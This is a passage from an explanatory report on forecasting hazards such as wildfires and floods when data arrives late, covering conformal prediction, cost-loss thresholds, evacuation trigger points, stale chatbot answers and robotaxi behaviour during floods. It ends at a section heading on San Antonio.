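A fire may stop at a river or jump across it. An ensemble of differing forecasts can represent both possibilities, but a single position with a margin of error can't. If the fire reaches a road by 4:00 in 30 of 100 forecasts, the estimated probability is 30 percent.

Physics-based fire models can take several hours per run, which makes large ensembles impractical in an emergency. Shaddy and colleagues trained an AI model to imitate one, using 140 simulations of US fires from 2023. The AI model takes the burned area, weather, terrain and vegetation, and generates many possible maps of when the fire will arrive at each point over the next three hours. Each map covers a square 3.2 km wide at 25-meter resolution. To forecast a full day, the model uses its output from each three-hour step as input for the next.

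Arrival-time maps also make it easier to use late observations. Suppose a clear satellite image taken at 2:00 arrives at 2:40 and shows no fire beyond a ridge. The program can still use it, because each map shows where its forecast put the fire at 2:00. In 40 of the 100 forecasts, the fire had passed the ridge by then, including 24 of the 30 in which it reaches the road by 4:00. If the program discards those 40, the fire reaches the road in 6 of the remaining 60, or 10 percent. Satellites miss some fires, so it is safer to reduce the weight of the 40 forecasts than to delete them.

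*Generative Algorithms for Wildfire Progression Reconstruction from Multi-Modal Satellite Active Fire Measurements* (2025) estimates a range of possible fire arrival times from satellite detections and terrain. These estimates of the fire's past spread could give a forecast a better starting point.

An ensemble can still understate uncertainty. All the forecasts from Shaddy and colleagues' model use the same weather inputs, so a wrong wind forecast can push them all in the wrong direction. The researchers also tested the model against the simulator it imitates, so the results don't show how well it predicts real fires.

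*Fire-EnSF* (Shi, Wang and Liu, 2025) tests a way to correct simulated fires with satellite observations. A common method, the ensemble Kalman filter, applies the predict-and-correct cycle to many simulated fires at once. But the simulator used in the paper draws a fire's edge as a polygon that gains corners as the fire grows, which makes it harder for the filter to track the edge accurately. The paper's alternative uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. In the paper's tests, based on four California fires, this method was more accurate and stable. The simulations had spot fires switched off, so the tests can't show how well the method would track a fire spread by embers, like the one in Altadena.

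### Setting margins from past errors

A probability is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often the event happens. If an app gives each of 100 roads a 30 percent chance of being closed, about 30 of them should be closed.

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction. Suppose a model has made 99 river forecasts, and its 90th-smallest error was 2.5 feet. If the next forecast is like the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than 2.5 feet. A forecast of 12 feet then becomes a range of 9.5 to 14.5 feet. The method works with any model.

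The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means the new case could have appeared anywhere in the sequence of past cases. The guarantee may fail during a record flood, when people need it most, because such a flood is unlike the past cases.

The guarantee also holds only on average, as *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. Over 1,000 days with ten floods, a model's predicted ranges could miss the river's level on all ten flood days and 90 ordinary ones and still meet a 90 percent target. The paper uses the statistics of rare events to improve the ranges for high-impact river flows.

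For fire maps, a related method, *conformal risk control*, can limit how much of a fire the map misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (2026) compares it with ordinary probability cutoffs in three types of model. The ordinary cutoffs captured between 7 and 72 percent of the fire area, while risk control guaranteed at least 95 percent with every model. A weak model met the target by drawing much larger evacuation zones. The best models' zones were 4.2 times smaller than those of the simplest type. Oversized zones can lead people who aren't in danger to evacuate and add to the traffic.

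### Adjusting the margin during a storm

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by letting the margin respond to recent errors. Their update rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here, α is the target miss rate, such as 10 percent, and α(t) is the rate the system currently uses to set its margin. The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how strongly the system reacts.

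With a target miss rate of 10 percent and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the next range. A correct range raises α(t) by 0.005, which narrows the next one slightly, so nine correct ranges cancel one miss. With a larger step size, the ranges adjust faster to a storm but are less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which included predicting stock market volatility.

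Over a long enough period, the actual miss rate approaches the target no matter how the data change, but this can take far longer than a flood lasts. With a step size of 0.005 and a 10 percent starting rate, the actual rate is guaranteed to be within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions. After 72 predictions, or six hours at one every five minutes, the guaranteed margin is more than 100 percentage points, so the miss rate could be anything.

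### When outcomes arrive late

The update rule depends on whether each prediction was right. If a crew takes an hour to check a road and the app makes a new prediction every five minutes, 12 predictions go out before the first mistake can affect the margin.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem for a fixed delay of τ steps. Their version of the rule is

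α(t+τ) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

With a delay of 12 steps, this is equivalent to 12 separate sequences that take turns, each learning from only one outcome in 12. In the example with 10,000 predictions, the guaranteed limit on the difference rises from 1.8 to about 22 percentage points.

In simulations with sudden changes, longer delays generally caused deeper drops in accuracy but didn't consistently lengthen the recovery. After the largest jump in average error, accuracy took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 steps and 114 with a delay of 40. The researchers chose a step size for each delay, and the larger step sizes at the longest delays may have sped up recovery. At one prediction every five minutes, 114 steps is nine and a half hours, longer than many flash floods. That time is partly due to how the researchers measured accuracy, as an average over 100 predictions.

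A late outcome is still useful if conditions haven't changed much. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the forecast errors' "memory", the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37 percent. If the memory is 30 minutes and outcomes arrive after an hour, the ratio is 2, and only 14 percent of the correlation remains. The ratio predicted performance well when errors faded smoothly, but much less well when conditions switched abruptly between two states, as they can in a flash flood.

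Late outcomes can also make a system overreact. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that a system may issue several predictions before it observes the effect of an adjustment. So it may keep widening its margin in response to old mistakes after the margin is wide enough.

Some outcomes never arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its guarantees to outcomes that arrive up to a fixed number of rounds late and discards any that take longer. Its error terms grow in proportion to this maximum delay. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) considers a system that can follow up only a few predictions at a time. The method chooses at random which ones to follow and gives their results extra weight to make up for the missing ones. If a prediction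 has a one in four chance of producing a result, for instance, that result counts four times. Following only a few predictions at once can be enough to approach the target about as quickly as following all of them.

A road agency could use the same approach by sending crews to a random sample of roads. If it checked only the roads that drivers complained about, its records would make the network look more dangerous than it was.

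### Roads nobody took

When an app predicts that a road is flooded and sends everyone another way, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Suppose it recommends 900 roads, 18 of which are flooded, and avoids 100, 40 of which are flooded. Drivers can reveal that the 18 recommended roads are flooded. But the app gets no data showing that 60 of the roads it avoided were open, so it can go on avoiding similar roads in every storm.

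*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a milder form of this problem, in which the system receives the true answer only if its prediction included it. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) go further in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* and assume that the system never receives feedback on whether any prediction it used was right. In each round, it can make a prediction or request the true answer, but not both.

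The method queries at random and uses each answer to score every margin it could have chosen. It queries in about one round in ten when there are 1,000 rounds, and about one in a hundred when there are a million. The paper also proves that choosing more cleverly when to query can't improve the guarantee against the worst possible sequence of events.

A navigation app should use a camera, a drone or a road crew to check whether a road is flooded. Sending a driver down the road would also reveal this, but at an unacceptable risk.

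### What users should see

Users need to know how old an observation of a hazard is and how likely it is to still be true. They also need "unknown" as a separate state, because a 50 percent estimate may come from two conflicting reports made a minute ago or from no reports at all.

| What the system has at 6:10 p.m. | What it could display |
|---|---|
| An officer saw the road open at 5:00, before an hour of heavy rain | "Open at 5:00 (70 minutes ago). About a 22% chance it is closed now." |
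| A driver saw water on the road at 5:55 | "Flooded at 5:55 (15 minutes ago)." |
| A river gauge stopped reporting at 5:10 | "Current level unknown. Last reading, at 5:10, was rising." |
| No observations | "Unknown. No reports for this road." |

An unknown road should also have its own color on the map, so that drivers don't read it as open.

The age displayed with data can be wrong. In June 2012, the NTSB warned pilots about cockpit displays of NEXRAD, the US weather radar network. The displays showed a mosaic of images from several radars, and they measured its age from when the provider created the mosaic, not from when the radars observed the weather. HeliHub's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert on Limitations of In-Cockpit Weather Radar Displays* (2012) reports that the agency cited two fatal accidents in which images labeled one minute old showed conditions that were up to five to eight minutes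 old.

On December 19, 2011, a small plane broke up near Bryan, Texas, killing the pilot and four passengers. According to AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, the radar images available to the pilot should have shown him staying clear of the rain, but he flew into a developing shower. The last three images should each have shown an age of one minute, but the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old. A storm moving at 40 mph covers less than a mile in one minute and more than five miles in eight. The NTSB said the displayed age could be wrong by as much as 15 to 20 minutes, although such large errors were unusual.

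One corrected age for the whole image would not fully solve the problem, because the data in an image can vary in age. Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves, in *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age*, examined a radar mosaic from December 2017 in which the data for some areas were three to four minutes old and the data for others were more than 13 minutes old. They describe a display that would show the age of the data under the user's cursor. The same feature would suit a fire map that combines satellite, camera and aircraft observations.

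### How people read old hazard maps

*Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment*, a dissertation, notes that pilots have treated delayed radar images as live and used them to choose a path around storms. In its experiment, 21 participants compared pairs of radar images and judged the images' ages from timestamps shown as a direct age, a clock or a time in UTC. They were fastest and most accurate with the direct age. UTC times, which many weather products use, led to slow and inaccurate answers when the delay was long. A driver under stress would probably also find "70 minutes ago" easier to use than "23:00 UTC".

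Another experiment tested how the sharpness of radar images affected pilots who had to continue or divert as heavy rain moved into their area. Pilots spent longer looking at the sharper images. The results suggested that sharper images encourage pilots to continue because the pilots expect to find a way around or between the storms. When the data is old, a sharp image can be more dangerous than a blurred one, because a gap it shows between storms may have closed.

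Both experiments involved aviation displays. They support stating the data's age directly and showing no more detail than the data justify, but they didn't measure whether seeing a probability on the screen would lead drivers or residents to make safer choices. The view through the window also strongly affected how pilots used the radar, and a driver approaching a flooded dip at night may not be able to check the display by looking outside.

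### Chat assistants

A web page usually shows when it was last updated, but a chat assistant may combine facts from several pages into one answer without their dates. This can make it harder for people to recognize old information.

In May 2025, California launched Ask CAL FIRE, a chatbot for the state's fire agency. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). According to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), reporters asked the bot whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, and it replied that the "latest" update, as of June 10, put containment at 50 percent. That figure was six days old, and containment had since reached 85 percent.

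The bot gave the date, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem, but the word "latest" suggested that nothing newer existed. A program can compare the date with the current time and write "six days ago" instead. In this case the error made the fire look less contained than it was, but the same delay could hide a fire's spread.

The bot also couldn't provide information about evacuation orders. Issac Sanchez, an agency official, told The Markup that the bot should say "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident" if a fire had no orders. That wording treats a missing entry as evidence that nobody has to leave. In west Altadena, the bot could have given that answer at 2:50 a.m., while deputies were evacuating homes. A safer answer would be, "The county had listed no order for your zone as of 2:50 a.m., but a neighboring zone is under an order."

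CAL FIRE tells the bot's users to follow their county sheriff and local emergency officials for evacuation orders. This avoids a wrong answer but leaves people to find the right page themselves. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that the agency could have avoided the bot's main failures by improving its existing systems. This is largely right when the problem is old data, since a chatbot that reads an outdated page will give an outdated answer.

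*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 factual questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that accuracy varied substantially between regions and fell sharply when the question was flawed. People in an emergency often ask flawed questions, such as "How fast is the fire moving east?" when it has already turned west.

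The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official government sources. It found many correct answers but large differences in quality, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Neither test focused on emergencies, and companies have since released newer models. A chatbot could do well on both tests and still be unsafe during a fire, because it can base its answer on news published that day but many hours before the latest evacuation order.

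## Choosing a safe default when data is too old

If a nowcast gives a 5 percent chance that a road is flooded, a navigation app must still route drivers either along that road or around it. The right choice depends on how much harm would result from sending a driver into floodwater, compared with sending one on an unnecessary detour.

### When to avoid a road

Suppose avoiding a road costs C, such as the time a detour takes, and entering it when it is blocked costs L. If the chance of a blockage is p, entering the road costs pL on average. Avoiding it costs C whether or not the road is blocked. The app should therefore avoid the road when pL is greater than C, or

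p > C/L.

If L is 20 times C, the app should avoid the road when the chance of a blockage is above 5 percent. If L is 1,000 times C, the limit is 0.1 percent.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and have used it since the 1960s to judge when a forecast justifies action. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* gives the same threshold for ensemble forecasts. Someone whose protection costs a tenth of the possible loss should act when at least a tenth of the ensemble's forecasts predict the event.

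### The greatest acceptable data age

The earlier formula for fading reports puts the chance that a road is closed at 1 − (1 − p0)e^(−λa), where p0 is the chance that the "open" report was wrong at the start, λ is the closure rate per hour and a is the report's age in hours. Setting this equal to C/L and solving for a gives the greatest age at which the report still justifies entering the road:

a = (1/λ) ln[(1 − p0)/(1 − C/L)].

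The formula applies only if p0 is below C/L. Otherwise, even a new report isn't reliable enough.

If the report was certainly right at the start and L is 1,000 times C, the logarithm is about 0.001. The app can then use the report for about an hour if the closure rate is 0.001 an hour, but for only about 1.2 minutes if the rate is 0.05 an hour. The table shows how quickly the limit shrinks as the stakes or the closure rate rise.

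| Cost of entering a blocked road | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the cost of avoiding it | 51 hours | 62 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 1 hour | 1.2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 100,000 times | 36 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

Many of these limits are shorter than the delay in any feed an app could use, including the one-to-four-minute delay for agency closures in Waze.

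The chance that the original report was wrong reduces the limit further. With L at 1,000 times C and a closure rate of 0.001 an hour, a 0.05 percent chance of error cuts the limit from an hour to 30 minutes. A 2 percent chance, the figure in the earlier table of fading reports, makes even a new report unusable, so the app would need more evidence, such as a live camera image of the road.

### Disputed costs and rare closures

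The formula is less precise than it looks because its inputs are often little better than guesses. The loss L, for example, has to average very different outcomes. A driver who meets a barrier in daylight may lose 20 minutes, while one who drives into deep water at night may die.

In a hypothetical example, a detour costs $5 in time and an agency values preventing a death at $10 million. If one in 1,000 drivers who reach the flooded road dies, deaths alone make L $10,000, or 2,000 times C, so the threshold is 0.05 percent. If one in 100 dies, the threshold falls to 0.005 percent, and the acceptable data age also falls by a factor of ten. An agency is unlikely to know which death rate applies to a particular road.

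People also disagree about whose losses to count. A taxi company that counts only damage to its car will accept more risk than its passenger would. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the cost-loss model with penalties for losses that build on each other and for trust lost through repeated false alarms. Its estimates of a forecast's value depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding losses.

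Closure rates are uncertain because closures are rare. Suppose a road has closed once in 20 hours of similar rain. The best estimate of λ is 0.05 per hour, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.0013 to 0.28. If L is 1,000 times C, the acceptable age could be anywhere from 13 seconds to 47 minutes.

A road that has never closed causes a worse problem. Its estimated closure rate is zero, so under the formula an app could use one report forever. But a road that stayed open through 100 hours of heavy rain could still have a closure rate of about 0.03 an hour, and at that rate the app could use a report for only two minutes. To be safe, designers can use the highest rate consistent with the road's record, but then the app will reject most roads whenever it rains.

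### When the detour is also dangerous

The basic rule assumes that avoiding the road is safe. Suppose instead that the detour has its own chance q of a blockage, with the same loss L. Taking the detour now costs C + qL on average, so the app should avoid the original road only when

p > C/L + q.

Suppose the main road has a 3 percent chance of being flooded, the detour has a 5 percent chance, and L is 1,000 times C. Under the basic rule, the driver takes the more dangerous detour because the main road's 3 percent risk is above the 0.1 percent limit. The corrected limit is 5.1 percent, so the driver stays on the main road.

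An app can easily make this mistake by rejecting the highway because the last report is 20 minutes old, then choosing a back road that has no reports at all. If both roads have the same closure rate and reports of the same age and quality, p equals q however old the reports are. The age of the data is then no reason to prefer the detour, although it may be a reason not to drive.

The app should include staying put among the options it compares. It can estimate the total expected harm of each option and choose the one with the least. Staying will often be safest on high ground in a flood, but it may be the most dangerous choice in the path of a fire, unless the fire is so close that driving away would be worse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that, at some point, telling everyone to drive away is more dangerous than directing them to a nearby refuge.

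### Average cost and the worst case

The cost threshold minimizes the average cost over many decisions. *Worst-case planning* instead avoids every place the hazard could have reached since the last observation. It needs an upper limit on the hazard's speed but no probabilities, which helps when closure rates are poorly known.

The drawback is that the area to avoid grows with the square of the data's age. A fire that can spread at up to 3 km an hour in any direction could be anywhere within 1.5 km of its last known position after 30 minutes, an area of about 7 square km. After three hours, the area is about 254 square km. If the fire can spread at 6 km an hour, the area after three hours is more than 1,000 square km and may include every road out of a town.

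A planner can also choose something between the two. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) compares a user's average losses with unusually large ones. In its example, a hazard has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring each day, protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, and the user makes 30 daily decisions. A more cautious warning system catches more hazards but raises more false alarms.

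The average loss is lowest when the system warns on 8 percent of the days without a hazard, while extreme losses are lowest when it warns on 23 percent of them. The table gives each policy's results, calculated from Stephenson's formulas, with one unprotected hazard counting as a loss of 1.

| Policy | Average false alarms in 30 days | Hazards caught | Average loss in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
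| Minimize the average loss | 2.3 | 47% | 0.81 |
| Minimize extreme losses | 6.7 | 75% | 0.99 |
| Always act | 29 | 100% | 3.00 |

Minimizing extreme losses protects against the worst months, but the average loss is about 22 percent higher than when minimizing the average loss, and only slightly lower than when never acting. Always acting makes the loss completely predictable but triples it.

Stephenson assumes that one day's hazard doesn't affect the next, but notes that real hazards often cluster, which makes extreme losses more important. Road hazards also cluster within a storm, so a bad assumption can endanger many drivers at once.

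Planning for the worst case makes sense for a navigation app as long as a safe way out remains. Once the area to avoid covers every exit, the app has to compare the risks of the remaining options.

### Trigger points for evacuations

Fire officials can plan for the worst case by choosing a *trigger point*, a place where a fire's arrival starts an evacuation. They often use a ridge, river or road because crews can recognize it easily. Mitchell, Gwynne and colleagues point out in *Integrating wildfire spread and evacuation times to design safe triggers* that such landmarks are often arbitrary and include no safety factor.

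In 2005, Cova, Dennison, Kim and Moritz proposed calculating the trigger points with a fire-spread model, according to Li et al. (2015). A program divides the land around the community into small cells and estimates how long a fire would take to spread from each cell to its neighbors. Working backward from the community, it adds up these times along the fastest paths until they equal the time needed to evacuate. The cells it reaches form a zone around the community, and a fire that crosses the edge of the zone triggers the evacuation order. The edge is farther out on the upwind side because fire arrives faster from that direction.

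If a fire spreads at a constant speed, the distance to the line is that speed multiplied by the evacuation time. In NIST's example, a community needs two hours to evacuate and the fire spreads at 4 mph, so the line is 8 miles away.

Evacuation time depends heavily on traffic. Li, Cova and Dennison (2019), in *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models*, simulated 744 households leaving Julian, California, by one highway. Getting 95 percent of the evacuees out took up to 160 minutes with an average of two vehicles per household, and up to 292 minutes with four. With four vehicles, the trigger line, which prompts an evacuation when the fire crosses it, therefore had to be much farther from the town.

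One simulation, with two vehicles per household, used a line that allowed time for only a quarter of the evacuees to get out. When the fire reached the community, the nearest car was 128 meters away from it. With a line that allowed time for 95 percent to get out, the nearest car was 9.7 km away. The simulations assumed that everyone got the warning at once and obeyed it, and that smoke didn't slow traffic, so a real evacuation could take longer.

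Data delay moves the line outward. If the news that a fire has crossed the line takes a time A to produce an order, and the evacuation then takes a time T, the line has to be at a distance of

v × (T + A).

The 2018 fire in Mati, Greece, which killed 104 people, is a realistic example of how fast a wildfire can spread. In *Avoiding Dire Wildfire Evacuations with Probabilistic Trigger Boundaries*, Kalogeropoulos reports that it spread at an average of 35 meters a minute, with bursts of up to 110, and estimates that the evacuation needed about 75 minutes. The table applies the formula to different delays, including the 67 minutes it took to issue the evacuation order for west Altadena.

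| Delay before the order | Line at 35 meters a minute | Line at 110 meters a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 km | 8.3 km |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 km | 9.4 km |
| 67 minutes | 5.0 km | 15.6 km |
| 3 hours | 8.9 km | 28.1 km |

The values in the last column are very conservative because the fire reached that speed only in bursts. NIST's evacuation times already include detection, assessment, the decision and notification, so a planner who uses them should add only the delays they leave out.

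Kalogeropoulos treats the fire's arrival time and the evacuation time as ranges because both are uncertain. Suppose a fire will arrive in 100 minutes, give or take 20, and the evacuation takes 75, give or take 6, as he estimated for Mati. If both times are normally distributed and these margins are standard deviations, the chance of finishing in time is about 88 percent. A 15-minute delay lowers it to 68 percent, and a 30-minute delay to 41 percent.

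According to Kalogeropoulos, it was already too late to evacuate Mati safely when the fire was first detected. His analysis used more than 500 simulated fires but only four estimates of the evacuation time, so the evacuation times are much less certain than the fire simulations.

In the 2018 Camp Fire in California, the line would have been farther from the town of Paradise than the fire's starting point. NIST reports that the fire covered 7 miles in an hour and a half before starting spot fires in Paradise, and that evacuating the town took at least four hours. At that speed, the line would have been more than 18 miles from town, so even an order issued at ignition would have been too late for some residents.

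NIST recommends that communities choose refuges in advance, such as large parking lots and sports fields, for people who can't get out in time. During the Camp Fire, first responders used 31 improvised refuges, which sheltered more than 1,200 people in the first 24 hours. These refuges were less dangerous than a road in the fire's path, but some were still very dangerous. NIST noted in March 2025 that communities had not yet put the calculated trigger lines into practice.

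### Routes with a way out

A driver may not learn that a road is closed until reaching the closure. Computer scientists study this as the *Canadian traveller problem*, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. The name refers to roads closed by sudden snow, according to *Exploring the Consequences of IED Deployment with a Generalized Linear Model Implementation* (2010).

*Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015) describes one version of the route-finding problem, in which a traveller has a map showing the length of each road and the chance that it is open. The traveller learns whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. The solution is a policy, a rule for what to do after each discovery, and the best policy gives the shortest average distance. The same method can minimize travel time instead.

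A driver has two routes out of a hypothetical valley. The canyon road takes 10 minutes and ends at a bridge. If the bridge is closed, the driver has to go back, which takes 10 minutes, and then take a highway for 30 minutes, for a total of 50 minutes. The river road takes 14 minutes and also ends at a bridge, but a side road just before it offers another way out. If that bridge is closed, the trip takes 20 minutes.

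If each bridge has a 20 percent chance of being closed, the canyon road takes an average of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 minutes,

while the river road takes

0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 minutes.

The river road is better on average, although the canyon road is shorter on the map. The difference matters even more if a fire will arrive in 30 minutes, because only the canyon road can leave the driver in the fire's path.

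The canyon road is faster on average if the chance of a closure is below about 12 percent. Under the earlier heavy-rain assumptions, with a 2 percent chance of error at the start and a closure rate of 0.2 an hour, the chance of a closure reaches 12 percent when the reports are about half an hour old. The app should then switch to the river road, even if it has received no new report about either bridge.

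The problem is much harder on a real road network because the number of possible discoveries grows very quickly. No known method finds the best policy quickly for every large network, so programs use approximations, including ones that simulate many possible trips.

Some researchers plan for the worst case by dropping the probabilities and assuming that an adversary chooses which roads to block. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024) describes a version in which the adversary can block a limited number of roads during the trip. In the networks studied in *The Canadian Traveller Problem on outerplanar graphs* (2024), a blockage can force the traveller back to the start.

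The standard problem leaves out two dangers. It assumes that roads don't change during the trip, but a flood can close the road behind a driver and cut off the way back. It also assumes that the only harm from finding a blockage is the extra travel, but at night a driver may not see floodwater before driving into it. A routing program for floods should therefore add a large penalty for roads where drivers can't see the hazard in time.

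When many people are following a plan, changing it takes time too. *Evacuation Planning on Time-Expanded Networks with Integrated Wildfire Information* (2024) distinguishes the time when a fire changes from the time when evacuation crews can carry out a new plan. Its test cases set these times close together to show a quick adjustment, so they don't show how well the method works with a long delay.

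### Practical defaults

A system whose data is too old has several cautious options, and each is unsafe in some situations.

| Default | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expire old data | Stops an old "open" report from justifying a route | The app treats roads without reports as open |
| Enlarge closures | Allows for the hazard's movement since the last observation | The larger closure covers the only exit |
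| Restrict service | Keeps vehicles out of areas with poor data | People there need the vehicles to escape |
| Slow down | Gives a driver more time to see a hazard and stop | A fire is approaching |
| Hand over to a person | Adds judgment and possibly newer information | The person is overloaded or has the same old data |
| Decline to route | Avoids giving false confidence | The driver has to leave and chooses a road without help |

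Slowing down can be the right choice in a flood but the wrong one in a fire. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 4 meters per second squared on a wet road. The car needs about 95 meters to stop from 80 km an hour, and about 32 meters from 40. If the headlights show floodwater 50 meters ahead, only the slower car stops in time. But if the driver is escaping a fire through a 6 km canyon, the slower car takes nine minutes to get out, twice as long as the faster one.

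Handing over to a person works for one stopped vehicle but may not work for a whole fleet. If 100 driverless cars stop at once and five operators need three minutes for each, the last car waits an hour, and the information that made it stop may be an hour older by then. The company could instead restrict service before the storm, as Waymo has done with its robotaxis, so that fewer cars need help.

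An app that does not recommend a route should still show the data it has, including recent observations, their ages and any official evacuation routes. If the screen goes blank, a driver who has to evacuate has less information than before.

The choice between these defaults depends mainly on whether waiting is safe. A driver parked on high ground can usually wait for a better observation of a flooded road. If a driver is in a canyon with a fire approaching, the app has to recommend something, even if its data is older than the normal limit.

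### The costs of false alarms

Every cautious default produces some false alarms, and a longer data delay produces more because officials have to act while the hazard is farther away. NIST illustrates this with a fire that changes direction by 15 degrees. A fire 1 mile from a town would end up about a quarter of a mile off its original path and probably still hit the town, but a fire 8 miles away would end up about 2 miles off and might miss. If the fire is moving at 4 mph and a 67-minute delay moves the trigger line from 8 miles to about 12.5, the same turn would put the fire more than 3 miles off its path.

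Li, Cova and Dennison note that needless evacuations disrupt communities, cost money and reduce officials' credibility. Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is less certain.

The clearest experimental evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings comes from a University of Washington study, which PreventionWeb describes as the first to show this effect. Participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, and some received advice from a computer. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 68 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64 percent were. The effect was moderate, and nobody in the experiment was in danger.

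Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found strong evidence that US deaths and injuries rise when more of an area's recent warnings have been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that actual false alarm ratios in southeastern US counties did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

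One of the two studies used casualty records, which capture real harm but not the reasons for it, and the other used a survey, which relies on what people say about their own behavior. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called the earlier research incomplete and inconclusive. Leaving home for days is also a greater burden than the brief sheltering that a tornado warning usually requires, so needless evacuations could damage trust more than these studies suggest.

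Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add compliance to the cost-loss model. C/L is still the best threshold for a warning if false alarms don't affect compliance, but a somewhat higher threshold works better if they reduce compliance.

A small difference in compliance can be enough to justify a higher threshold. In a simplified version of their model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If C/L is 10 percent, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 percent cuts the share of warnings that are false alarms from 45 to 40 percent. It also loses about 1 percent of the savings from warnings, but a rise in compliance from 60 to 61 percent would more than make up for that. Severe floods and fires have much lower probabilities on most days, so the gain could be smaller for them.

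Officials can also protect trust without issuing fewer warnings. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms because this openness can reduce skepticism. A navigation app could do this by explaining afterwards why it avoided a road that turned out to be open.

### When everyone gets the same advice

A cautious route for one driver can become dangerous when an app gives it to thousands. Li, Cova and Dennison found that cars queued where evacuation routes converged, and a fire near such a junction could trap them. Closing one exit as a precaution sends more traffic to the others.

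A town may have few evacuation routes to choose from. In Paradise, the 2008 Humboldt Fire affected three of the four exit routes while nearly a third of the town was evacuating, according to NIST. In the Camp Fire ten years later, the advancing fire closed the eastern routes, and heavy traffic moved to a road called Skyway. Spot fires then reached Skyway and trapped some drivers in the queue.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 cars have to leave a town within an hour. The town has a main road and a detour, and each can carry 600 cars an hour. Based on old data, the main road has a 10 percent chance of being blocked, while a recent report confirms the detour is open. If an app sends everyone to the detour, 600 cars get out and 400 are still in the queue when the fire arrives.

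If the app sends half the cars each way, everyone gets out in 50 minutes unless the main road is blocked, in which case up to 500 cars may be trapped. Splitting the traffic leaves an average of at most 50 cars behind, whereas sending everyone on the detour is certain to leave 400 in the fire's path. A planner who looks only at the worst case would still choose the detour for everyone, because 400 is fewer than 500.

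## Robotaxis in flash floods and a city blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has tried several cautious defaults on public streets. Its cars have slowed for floodwater, stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for advice from remote staff. The company has also closed roads to its cars and suspended service in whole cities. Most of these defaults failed at least once between December 2025 and November 2026.

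### What the car detects and what it gets from outside

A Waymo car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The sensors' data is a fraction of a second old, but it covers only what is in view, and heavy rain can scatter the lidar's light. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that driverless cars typically struggle to estimate precisely how deep a puddle is. A car may therefore detect water but be unable to tell whether it can drive through.

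An old map could help here. If a detailed map shows that the road dips 60 cm below the water's edge, the water is about 60 cm deep at the lowest point. Roads rarely change shape, so a map made months earlier would be good enough unless the flood had washed the road away.

The car depends on Waymo's maps and weather monitoring for roads it can't see. Waymo says it adjusts its service based on forecasts, official alerts and live conditions, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

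Remote staff can also help, within limits. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that agents had twice reversed a robotaxi out of floodwater with one of its journalists inside. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest maneuvers and supply context but can't drive the car. Whether staff drive or only advise, the car needs a working connection and a person free to respond.

### San Antonio, April 20, 2026

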